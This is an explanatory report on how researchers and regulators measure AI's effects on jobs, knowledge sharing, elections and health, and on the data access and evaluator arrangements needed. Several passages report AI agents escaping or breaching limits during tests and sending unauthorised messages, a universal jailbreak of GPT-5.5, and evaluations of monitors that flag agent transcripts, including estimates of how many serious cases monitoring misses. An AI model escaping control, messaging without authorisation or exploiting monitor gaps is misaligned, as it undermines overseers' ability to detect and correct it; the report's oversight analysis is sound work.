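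Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Raymond acknowledges support from a Microsoft Research fellowship. Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot. It isn't obvious which result the company would prefer. Evidence that Copilot closes off entry-level jobs would be bad publicity, but it could also persuade employers that the product saves them money. The ties matter mostly because other researchers would need GitHub's private sales records to repeat the analysis.

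Even with these doubts, the study is better evidence than any comparison of occupations that AI caused some of the fall in junior programming jobs. Remote work can't explain the result unless it happened to change at the same time as each firm's contract review. But the data end in June 2025, when Copilot mainly suggested code and answered questions. Agents that carry out whole tasks could have a larger or different effect.

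### From firms to the whole economy

A fall in hiring at firms that adopt AI doesn't imply an equal national fall. People those firms turn away may find work elsewhere, and firms that adopt AI may take customers from firms that don't. Both effects also distort comparisons between the two groups of firms, because they change hiring at the firms without AI, which the comparison assumes are unaffected.

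In an invented example, two firms would each hire 100 junior programmers a year without AI, and only one of them adopts it.

| What happens | Hired by the adopter | Hired by the other firm | Difference between the firms | Change in total hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other firm hires some of the people the adopter turned away | 70 | 120 | −50 | −10 |
| The adopter wins customers from the other firm | 100 | 70 | +30 | −30 |

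In the first case, comparing the firms makes AI look five times as harmful as it is. In the second, AI appears to create jobs even though total hiring falls by 30. Randomly choosing which firm gets AI wouldn't solve either problem, because each firm's hiring affects the other's.

The 19% gap between occupations could overstate AI's effect on employment for a similar reason. If some young people who would have become programmers took less exposed jobs instead, they lowered employment in one group and raised it in the other, so the gap counts them twice. Total employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss. The young people who took those jobs may still be worse off if the jobs pay less or teach them less.

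Raymond and Dillon also estimated how much of the overall hiring slowdown at the firms they studied was due to Copilot. Between 2022 and 2024, the average firm's technical hiring fell from 55.3 people a quarter to 39.2, which also happens to be a 29% drop. The share they attribute to Copilot depends heavily on which firms they assume responded to it.

| Assumption | Share of the slowdown due to Copilot |
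|---|---|
| Every firm's hiring fell by the average effect of a review | 10% |
| Hiring fell only at firms that adopted Copilot because of a review | 19% |
| Hiring fell by the same proportion at every firm that adopted Copilot | 51% |

Even by the highest figure, about half of the slowdown has other causes, such as interest rates, the end of the pandemic hiring boom and changes in the tax treatment of software research. All three calculations assume that firms without Copilot would have hired just as many people if nobody had adopted it, an assumption that is false in the invented example.

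National statistics include people who move between firms, but researchers have no second country to compare that is identical except for its use of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. This is good evidence against very large job losses so far, but it can't rule out a loss of entry-level programming jobs, which are too small a share of employment to change the total much.

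### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Outside employment, researchers have sometimes found a better comparison group. Activity on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer website for programmers, fell after ChatGPT's release, but websites lose users for many reasons.

In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. They also compared it with mathematics forums, since early ChatGPT was weak at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites.

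This is the same difference-in-differences design as the comparisons of occupations, but it has two advantages. Access to ChatGPT differed sharply between countries for reasons unrelated to Stack Overflow. People can also stop posting questions as soon as they have an alternative, whereas employers may take years to change how they hire, which gives other causes more time to affect the results. The fall was larger for the most widely used programming languages, which fits with ChatGPT being the cause because models learn most about languages with plenty of public code.

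ChatGPT also had some effect on the comparison sites, because some programmers in Russia and China found ways to use it. This would make the true effect larger than 25%. Russia had also invaded Ukraine nine months before the release, and many Russian programmers left the country, so activity on the Russian site may have changed for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. Using several comparison sites makes the result less dependent on any one of them.

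The finding doesn't show whether programmers are worse off. Someone who gets a good answer from a chatbot benefits, but the next person with the same problem can't find that answer through a search engine. The researchers found no significant change in how users rated the remaining posts, and experienced and new users cut back on posting by similar amounts. The site therefore seems to have lost useful contributions as well as repetitive questions from beginners.

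### Elections and other changes without a comparison group

Researchers cannot find a comparison group of voters unaffected by AI to measure its effect on a national election. All voters live through the same campaign, and those who never see AI-generated propaganda may hear about it from those who do. National elections may also be four or five years apart, and because ballots are secret, researchers cannot check how each person voted.

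Suppose a fake recording of a candidate spreads online in the last week of a campaign and her support falls by three points. A poor debate or bad economic news could also have caused the drop. Comparing people who heard the recording with people who didn't would suffer from selection bias, because the recording probably spread more among people who already followed her opponents.

Investigators can often still show that the recording was fake, who first posted it and how many accounts played it. Researchers can also play a similar recording to a random half of a group of volunteers, tell them afterward that it was fake, and measure whether their opinions changed. That would show whether such a recording can persuade listeners, but not how many real voters changed their minds in a week when the candidate was denying the recording and newspapers were exposing it.

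A limit on how many voters heard the recording can sometimes rule out that it decided the election. If the candidate lost by 100,000 votes and at most 20,000 voters heard it, it couldn't have cost her the election directly, because even if all 20,000 had switched from her to her opponent, the margin would have changed by only 40,000. If she lost by 10,000 votes, the recording could have decided the result, but that doesn't show that it did. This limit is less reliable if many people heard about the recording second-hand.

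If a platform added a warning to the recording for a randomly chosen half of its users, researchers could use the other half as a comparison group to measure whether the warning reduced sharing. This would help the platform decide how to handle the next fake, though it wouldn't measure how the first one affected the election.

Gradual changes, such as a loss of trust in the news, are even harder to attribute to AI because they have no clear starting date. Researchers can check whether a trend has features that AI would produce but other causes would not, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did when they separated occupations by how people used Claude. For example, if AI fakes are making people distrust the news, trust in video and audio should fall faster than trust in printed reports. If trust in all three falls at the same rate, political division or a general loss of faith in institutions is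 a more likely explanation.

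## Access to the data

The best evidence that AI reduced junior hiring came from joining GitHub's records of which firms had bought Copilot with Revelio Labs' data on who started and left jobs. Neither company had both sets of data. Most questions about AI's effects are similarly hard to answer because one organisation has records of who used AI and another has records of what happened next.

### Who holds what

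| Holder | What it has | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and the companies that run their models | Conversations, model versions, amount of use | What users did with the answers |
| Companies that build products on the models | What the product is for, who the customers are | Changes inside the model |
| Employers, schools and hospitals | Finished work, test results, patients' recovery | Use of AI through personal accounts |
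| Governments | Employment, earnings and health records | Who used AI |

The company that runs a model isn't always the one that made it. Stein and colleagues give the example of Mistral Large, which Microsoft runs on its own servers for the developer, Mistral. Microsoft processes what people type, but its customers expect it to keep this private. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, there may be no central record of how they use it.

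The strongest studies of cause and effect needed records of who had access to AI, and of outcomes for those people and a comparison group. In a trial in Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues linked clinicians' logins to their patients' health two weeks later. Cui and colleagues linked lists of who had been offered Copilot to records of pull requests. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked workers' survey answers to government data on pay and hours. Researchers running a small trial like METR's can collect all the data themselves, but nobody can do that for a whole labour market.

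Usage data has to be linked to outcome data for individual people or firms. Suppose an AI company reports that 40% of accountants use its product, and the government reports that accountants' average pay rose by 3%. If everyone started on the same pay, these figures would fit users gaining 7.5% and the others nothing, but they would also fit everyone gaining 3%, with AI making no difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could match Anthropic's usage data to payroll records only by occupation, so they couldn't check whether the employers that used Claude were the ones hiring fewer young people.

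### Ways to get access

| Route | What it reveals | What it hides | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals that companies publish | How much people use AI, and for what | Anything the company chose not to count | The company |
| Company programmes for researchers | Answers to some of the researchers' own questions | Usually the conversations themselves | The company, at any time |
| Secure rooms | Detailed records, possibly joined to other sources | Whatever the holders didn't supply | The holders, unless a law compels them, and whoever approves projects |
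| Conversations donated by users | Full text that others can analyse again | People who don't volunteer | Each user |
| Legal protection for independent testing | How a system responds to testers | How everyone else uses it | The company can still refuse special access |
| Compulsory requests | Records a company would rather keep | Often everything, from the public | Nobody, though the company may be able to appeal |

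Anthropic lets some outside researchers use Clio, its system for grouping conversations. Programmes like this are the quickest way for researchers to get access, but a company can close them. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, notes that Twitter, now X, withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, in 2024. A five-year study of chatbot users that relied on such a programme could lose access to its data before it finished.

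The data may also be incomplete. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) cites studies in which the platforms' official research tools left out about half of the content shown to users in Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's For You feed. Researchers can only detect these gaps by comparing the data with what appeared on real users' screens.

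A *secure room* is a computer system in which approved researchers can analyse records but not copy them. Staff check the results before releasing them, for instance to remove a count so small that it could identify someone. Statistics offices have long used such systems for tax and health data. They are particularly good for linking datasets, because a neutral body can replace the names in an AI company's records and an employer's records with matching codes, and neither organisation has to see the other's data. The difficulty is getting AI companies to hand over the records. Stein and colleagues point to a 2017 British law that lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to supply specific data. A government could pass a similar law for AI.

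Researchers can ask users to donate their data instead of asking the companies for it. The best-known example is WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to let researchers record them in exchange for free access. These people may not be typical users, and they may avoid embarrassing subjects. People in the EU can also use data protection law to get a copy of the data a company holds about them and pass it on, but these copies are often poor, according to Stravato Emes. TikTok's contained links to videos instead of the videos themselves, and the links later stopped working.

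Donation has a large advantage over the other routes because people who give researchers their conversations can also agree to take a test or share their school results. Researchers can then link AI use to an outcome with each person's consent. This would work for a study of a few thousand pupils, but not for rare harms, which might not happen to any of them.

Researchers who want to test a system themselves need legal protection. Contracts can forbid testing, as did the licence that Ho and colleagues' law school nearly signed. A tester who breaks the terms of service may also lose her account or be sued. A law could protect testing done in good faith, and social media offers a recent precedent. Samuel (2026) reports in *X's Data Access Remedies* that in July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's promise to state in its terms that eligible researchers may *scrape* (automatically collect)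 public data. Similar wording from AI companies would make it safer to look for faults in a chatbot, though testers would still see only their own conversations.

### A legal right to data

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates the largest online platforms and search engines, gives researchers a legal right to data under Article 40. Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that the article covers two kinds of data. Since 2023, eligible researchers have had a right to data that anyone can see on a platform, such as public posts. Since October 2025, researchers who pass a stricter check have also been able to apply for data that the company keeps private.

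For private data, a national regulator makes the decision. Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* sets out the procedure.

1. Researchers apply to the regulator in their own country or in the country where the company has its EU base, which is usually Ireland.
2. The regulator in the company's country decides whether they qualify. They must be independent of commercial interests, able to protect the data, and studying a "systemic risk", such as harm to elections, public health or children.
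3. If they qualify, the regulator formally requests the data from the company.
4. The company can ask for changes, go to mediation or challenge the request in court.
5. The researchers get access, and the regulator can end it if they stop meeting the conditions.

The regulator also sets the technical and legal terms of access, according to Agence Europe, so a company can't defeat a request by offering the data in a useless form. That makes Article 40 a good model for AI, but it has started slowly. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some of them about AI features. Matheson, an Irish law firm, reported around that time that the Irish regulator had not yet sent any company a request. One of the earliest applications came from AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, which asked how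 many people still visit websites after reading Google's AI-written summaries.

Even the right to public data took years to enforce. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that X granted only 4.7% of the requests it received. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give one group access for a study of the Hungarian elections. The same group had lost an earlier case about German elections because it sued too late. A researcher who took an AI company to court might win only after the model she wanted to study was no longer available.

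Article 40 of the Digital Services Act will soon apply to an AI chatbot. The European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties start by January 2027, according to its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. About 159 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function each month, above the law's threshold of 45 million.

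It is uncertain how much this will open up. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, doubt that the law clearly covers conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web, but they see a case for including them because OpenAI must assess the risks of systems related to its search function. The law also never defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by offering only anonymous totals in formats they choose, which for ChatGPT might be little more than OpenAI already publishes.

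Access under Article 40 also depends on the purpose of the research. A study of whether ChatGPT harms teenagers' mental health would probably count as research on a systemic risk, but a study of whether it makes accountants faster probably wouldn't, so Article 40 can't supply most of the evidence on productivity or jobs.

### The Commission's requests to AI developers

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission a separate power to demand information from AI developers. Before this power took effect, the Commission relied on developers to share information voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in the spring of 2026, while Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings about it.

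The power took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission's AI Office first used it later that month. It asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In separate requests, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. The requests are legally binding, and a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can be fined. If the answers aren't sufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

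The Commission then demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's breaches by their agents. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that it had done so by 9 October. On 6 November it sent more questions. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since.

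Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked a full picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A duty to answer questions works best alongside a duty to keep logs, because regulators can't obtain records that nobody kept.

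Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, cites unnamed sources as saying that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It could eventually fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales. But the AI Act exempts some research, and the breaches happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the breaches.

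These requests do little for researchers outside government, because the answers go to the Commission, which uses them to check whether companies obey the law. They could still help indirectly. Stein and colleagues note that a government has to know a lot about an industry before it can ask for the right data, and the AI Office should learn from the replies what records companies keep.

### Objections to sharing

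Privacy is the most serious objection, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a colleague, and combining records makes people easier to identify. Suppose a file has no names but gives each person's town, occupation and year of birth. If a town has 20,000 adults and one in 200 is a nurse, there are 100 nurses. If one in 50 of those nurses was born in 1980, only two people fit, and a neighbour might well work out which of them had asked a chatbot about depression.

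Researchers rarely need the conversation itself. To study whether AI helps nurses, they need to know that a nurse used it for a medical question, and a model can add that label inside the company's own systems. If a record's birth year and other details match only two nurses, giving the decade of birth instead would raise that to about 20. Researchers can analyze the usage data linked to other records in a secure room, and they can add random noise to the totals they publish to help protect the people counted in them.

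The text of chatbot conversations is much harder to release safely. EU competition law already requires Google to share search records with rivals. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* describes how the Commission improved the rules for anonymizing those records but left some weaknesses. Chatbot conversations are longer and more personal than searches, so companies should release their text only with users' consent.

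Companies also worry about trade secrets, since a table of which industries use a model would show competitors where to find customers. But studies of AI's effects don't need a company's most valuable secrets, such as its model weights or training methods. This is a better answer than Stein and colleagues' reply that more competition might be good for the economy, which is unlikely to persuade the company. A regulator could also combine several companies' figures, or delay publication for six months while letting researchers use current data in a secure room.

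Promises to business customers are an obstacle, because a hospital or bank may have bought an AI system on condition that nobody else sees what its staff type. But the customer can give permission, and it often holds the outcome data that researchers also need. The customer could run the researchers' analysis on its own computers and send back only the totals. New contracts could allow this from the start. Under existing contracts, researchers would have to ask each customer, and the customers that agree may be the ones with the best results.

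The remaining worry is that someone will misuse what researchers learn. As with reports on dangerous tasks, researchers can publish how often people tried to get around a model's safeguards and share the methods only with the developer and a government body. Governments could misuse the records too, for example to find out who asked about an illegal abortion. A new government may not keep earlier promises about how officials will use the data, so it is safer never to collect names or exact questions.

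### A minimum data set

Much of the research on AI in use could start from six pieces of information, none of which requires anyone to read a conversation.

| Information | Why researchers need it | Who can usually supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | To see whether a change followed an update | The developer |
| Date | To match use with updates, outages and other events | The developer or the product's maker |
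| Type of task | To tell a change in the model from a change in what people ask of it | The product's maker |
| Type of user | To compare groups such as beginners and experts, and see who is missing | The product's maker or the employer |
| Outcome | To see what came of using AI | The employer, school, hospital or government |
| Number of uses | To turn counts of errors or incidents into rates | The developer |

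Leaving out even one of these can reverse a result. In an invented example, an insurer's AI system assesses 10,000 claims with an old model and 10,000 with a new one, and reviewers later check them all for errors.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple claims | 90 errors in 9,000 (1%) | 40 errors in 5,000 (0.8%) |
| Complex claims | 100 errors in 1,000 (10%) | 400 errors in 5,000 (8%) |
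| All claims | 190 errors in 10,000 (1.9%) | 440 errors in 10,000 (4.4%) |

The new model makes fewer errors on both kinds of claim, but its overall error rate is more than twice as high because staff trusted it with more of the complex ones. If the data didn't include the type of task, the insurer would probably go back to the worse model.

Researchers need more precise records of model versions than those proposed to governments so far. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register their most capable models with the government and check the entries twice a year. Models change more often than that, so researchers would need a log of every change, even when the product's name stays the same.

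Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask how many minutes a month each service is unavailable, so that they can limit the damage from outages as people come to rely on AI. If companies also reported the date and time of each outage, researchers could treat it as a small natural experiment, like the suspension of Fable 5 but with less warning and less time for people to switch to another model.

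The data set also needs a comparison group of people and cases with no AI use. AI companies have no records of work done without AI, so employers, schools and hospitals would have to record the same outcomes for that work.

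## Which institutions should do the measuring

An institution that measures AI's effects has to obtain records from several organisations, link them, wait years for some results, and publish its findings even if they are unwelcome. This requires access to data, independence from the companies it studies, legal authority, skill in AI and statistics, and lasting funds, and no existing institution has all five.

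The right institution also depends on what needs measuring. Checking a company's *safety practice* means finding out whether it controls its models as well as it claims, such as whether anyone reads the alerts when an agent misbehaves. Measuring *effects on society* means finding out what AI has done to people's work, health or education. A company could pass every safety check even if its chatbot made pupils worse at mathematics. Most arrangements that companies and governments made in 2026 cover only safety practice.

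### Seven candidates

| Candidate | Access | Independence | Legal authority | Skill | Lasting funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Records of use, few outcomes | Low | None over other companies | High in AI | While business is good |
| Organisations that use AI | Outcomes, some records of use | Mixed | Over their own staff and contracts | Often low in evaluation | Little for evaluation |
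| Independent evaluators | Whatever developers allow | Depends on who pays | None | High in testing models | Mostly grants and contracts |
| Government AI institutes | Mostly what developers allow | High from companies, low from ministers | Usually weak, though the EU's AI Office is an exception | High in testing models | Depends on each budget |
| Sector regulators | Outcomes in one sector | Fairly high | Strong in that sector | High in the sector, often low in AI | Fairly secure |
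| Statistical offices | Outcomes for a whole country | High, with some political risk | Often strong | High in surveys and linking records | Fairly secure |
| Universities | Whatever others share | High, unless a company funds the work | None | High in establishing cause and effect | Grants of a few years |

Developers can measure things that nobody else can see. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude does. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the share of Anthropic's work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area.

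The weakness of this index is that Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If a model tends to exaggerate AI's contribution, the 26% is too high, and if a newer model rates differently from an older one, some of the rise could come from the change of rater. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work, as well as the lack of a standard method. An outside team could check the index by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's answers. Anthropic says it plans to have independent evaluators monitor its main figures. For now, public knowledge of how far AI has automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* puts it. (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University.)

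Organisations that use AI have data on outcomes that developers lack. Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic chain, could give its AI tool to a random half of its clinical officers and let researchers find out whether patients recovered. Few organisations do this. Ho and colleagues describe a leading US law firm whose lawyers tried out an AI assistant for more than a year, apparently without rigorously measuring whether it made them more productive. The manager who chose a product also has a reason not to examine its results too closely.

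Independent evaluators are mostly small nonprofits that test models and review companies' claims. METR, for example, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of Claude automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's argument relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version in line with its updated review, but an evaluator in this position still depends on what the company chooses to show it.

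The UK's AI Security Institute has plenty of skill but little power to compel companies. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, experts at the institute found a *universal jailbreak*, a way around the model's safeguards that works for many different requests, in only six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute couldn't properly test the final version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the British and American institutes as voluntary. The UK institute can also study effects on people, as it did in the four-week trial of friendly and cold chatbots, which needed no company's permission because it used an open-weight model.

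Sector regulators have legal powers, but only over certain products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, and their makers must report deaths and serious injuries. A general chatbot falls largely outside this system, even if millions of people ask it about chest pains, because its maker doesn't sell it as a medical device.

Statistical offices can survey a whole economy, as the US Census Bureau does when it asks businesses whether they use AI. But surveys alone can't show what difference AI made. Better records of AI use would help. Stein and colleagues point to a possible model in the UK, where payment companies regularly send combined transaction data to the Office for National Statistics.

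Universities have produced much of the best evidence on cause and effect, but they can rarely collect the data themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford have updated their study of young workers several times, much as a statistical office would. The updates rely on payroll records from ADP and usage data published by Anthropic, and they might end if either company stopped providing its data.

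### What governments have set up

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act sets the broadest duty to monitor AI in use. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams, will have to collect and analyse data on how their products perform for as long as people use them. This is known as *post-market monitoring*.

So far Article 72 has produced no evidence, because the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. It also leaves the monitoring to the maker, mainly to check that the system still complies with the Act. A hiring tool could remain accurate and unbiased while employers who used it hired fewer beginners, and the maker would have no duty to find out.

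Two US states have turned to auditors. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of the most capable models to undergo annual audits from 2028, so they haven't yet had to undergo one. California has opted for a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help buyers find auditors, but it doesn't guarantee that the audits are good, and it can't replace a requirement to be audited. Neither state's measure is designed to find out how AI is affecting its schools or labour market.

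The federal government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The single page commits each company to four layers of oversight, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Kumari, in *US AI accord*, explain:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry.
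- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and sees that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both claim to have passed an outside audit after very different examinations. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) says the deal has a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. The question is a good one, although her company sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements for auditors.

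AVERI's framework for auditing AI companies is one attempt at a common standard. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the organisation in January 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the framework defines four levels of assurance. If companies had to state the level of each audit, readers could tell a brief document review from a deep investigation.

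The accord's text allows for the possibility that governments will turn the four layers into law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. In October the president also created a federal Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The arrangement that has progressed fastest is the *embedded evaluator*, an outsider who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such evaluators, as did OpenAI's Sam Altman.

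Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had company computers, office space and internal tools. They can talk to employees much as colleagues would. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

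These terms apply only to the highest of three levels of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing what Anthropic says about biological and chemical weapons, has the lowest level and needs the company's approval to publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they worried about trade secrets.

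Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, has closer commercial ties. Anthropic pays for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture could lose a valuable partner if its report is critical, though these ties don't prove that it will be lenient.

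METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, according to METR's *Updates*. METR had already reviewed earlier risk reports without employee-level access, so the existence of these reviews doesn't show how much the new arrangement adds.

OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with four evaluators. The AI commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the details.

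| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run; the scope of a broader study of monitoring is still under discussion |
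| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These agreements may fulfill OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord, as the company says, but thezvi argues that they fall well short of what Altman promised. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

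Staff may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva. The dispute could discourage others from talking to evaluators, whoever is right. Before the attack on Hugging Face, one team at OpenAI had known for weeks about the agents' unauthorised messages, and an evaluator would have needed someone on that team to mention them to find out.

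The team's small size is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams. Banks also can't choose their examiners or send them away.

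Six people can still learn a lot if they sample at random. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week and passes about 50 of the most serious to human reviewers. Suppose METR read a random sample of the other flagged transcripts and found nothing serious. By a standard approximation, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the share of serious cases would be:

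3 ÷ number of transcripts read

With 300 transcripts, the limit is 1%, so the system could still be missing up to 1,000 serious cases a week. With 3,000 transcripts, the limit falls to 0.1%, or 100 cases a week. Six people would need about a week to get through 3,000 transcripts at five minutes each.

Sampling works much less well for transcripts that the system never flagged. Since it flags only one or two in every 1,000, at least 50 million must go unflagged each week. Even if a sample of 3,000 contained no serious cases, there could still be up to 50,000 among the unflagged transcripts. A better way to find rare failures there is to plant known examples of bad behaviour and see whether the system catches them. METR has tested parts of the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI by trying to get around it, and found new weaknesses each time.

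METR's access to AI companies will not show what AI does to the people who use it. Even at Anthropic, where that access is deepest, METR cannot see customer data. The restriction is reasonable because it protects customers, but it means an embedded evaluator could spend a year at the company without learning whether Claude makes nurses better at their jobs.

### What drug regulators do

Medicine has a long-established system for measuring products before and after release. Drug companies first run randomized trials to show that a drug works and is acceptably safe. Trials often include a few thousand people at most, so they can miss a side effect that harms one patient in 10,000. After approval, the FDA collects reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies. Like reports of AI incidents, these don't include the total number of people who used the product, so they can't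 be used on their own to calculate how often harm occurs.

The FDA fills that gap with Sentinel, a network of health insurers and hospital groups.

1. Each member puts its records of prescriptions and diagnoses into a common format and keeps them on its own computers.
2. The FDA writes one program to answer a question, such as how often people taking a new drug go to hospital with bleeding.
3. Every member runs the program on its own records and usually sends back only totals.
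4. The FDA combines the totals and compares them with those for people taking a different drug.

The blood thinner Pradaxa shows why both reports and records are useful. After it went on sale in the United States in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. In 2012 the agency used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare new users of Pradaxa with new users of warfarin, an older drug with the same purpose. Bleeding was no more common with Pradaxa. Doctors had probably been quicker to report bleeding with Pradaxa because the drug was new, while they already knew that warfarin could cause it. The comparison only partly adjusted for differences between the two groups of patients, but the reports alone would have been much more misleading.

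AI regulators could copy several parts of the FDA's Sentinel system. Sending the analysis program to the data, as Sentinel does, would help protect both privacy and trade secrets. Drug companies don't control Sentinel's analysis of their products, and the FDA can act on the results. Stein and colleagues note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective steps.

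Some methods of monitoring drugs are harder to apply to AI. A prescription states a dose, but "uses AI" could mean three questions a month or three hours a day. Suppose heavy use of a chatbot lowers pupils' test scores by five points and light use has no effect. If a fifth of the pupils recorded as users are heavy users, the average fall among users is only one point, and a study could easily miss it. The number of messages is a poor substitute for a dose, because the same number may help a pupil who asks for explanations and harm one who asks for answers.

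A drug also stays chemically the same for decades, so evidence about it remains useful. An AI product can change several times in a year. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can still generate enough data in a few weeks, but the maker of a specialised tool used in a few dozen clinics may replace the model before anyone has measured its effects.

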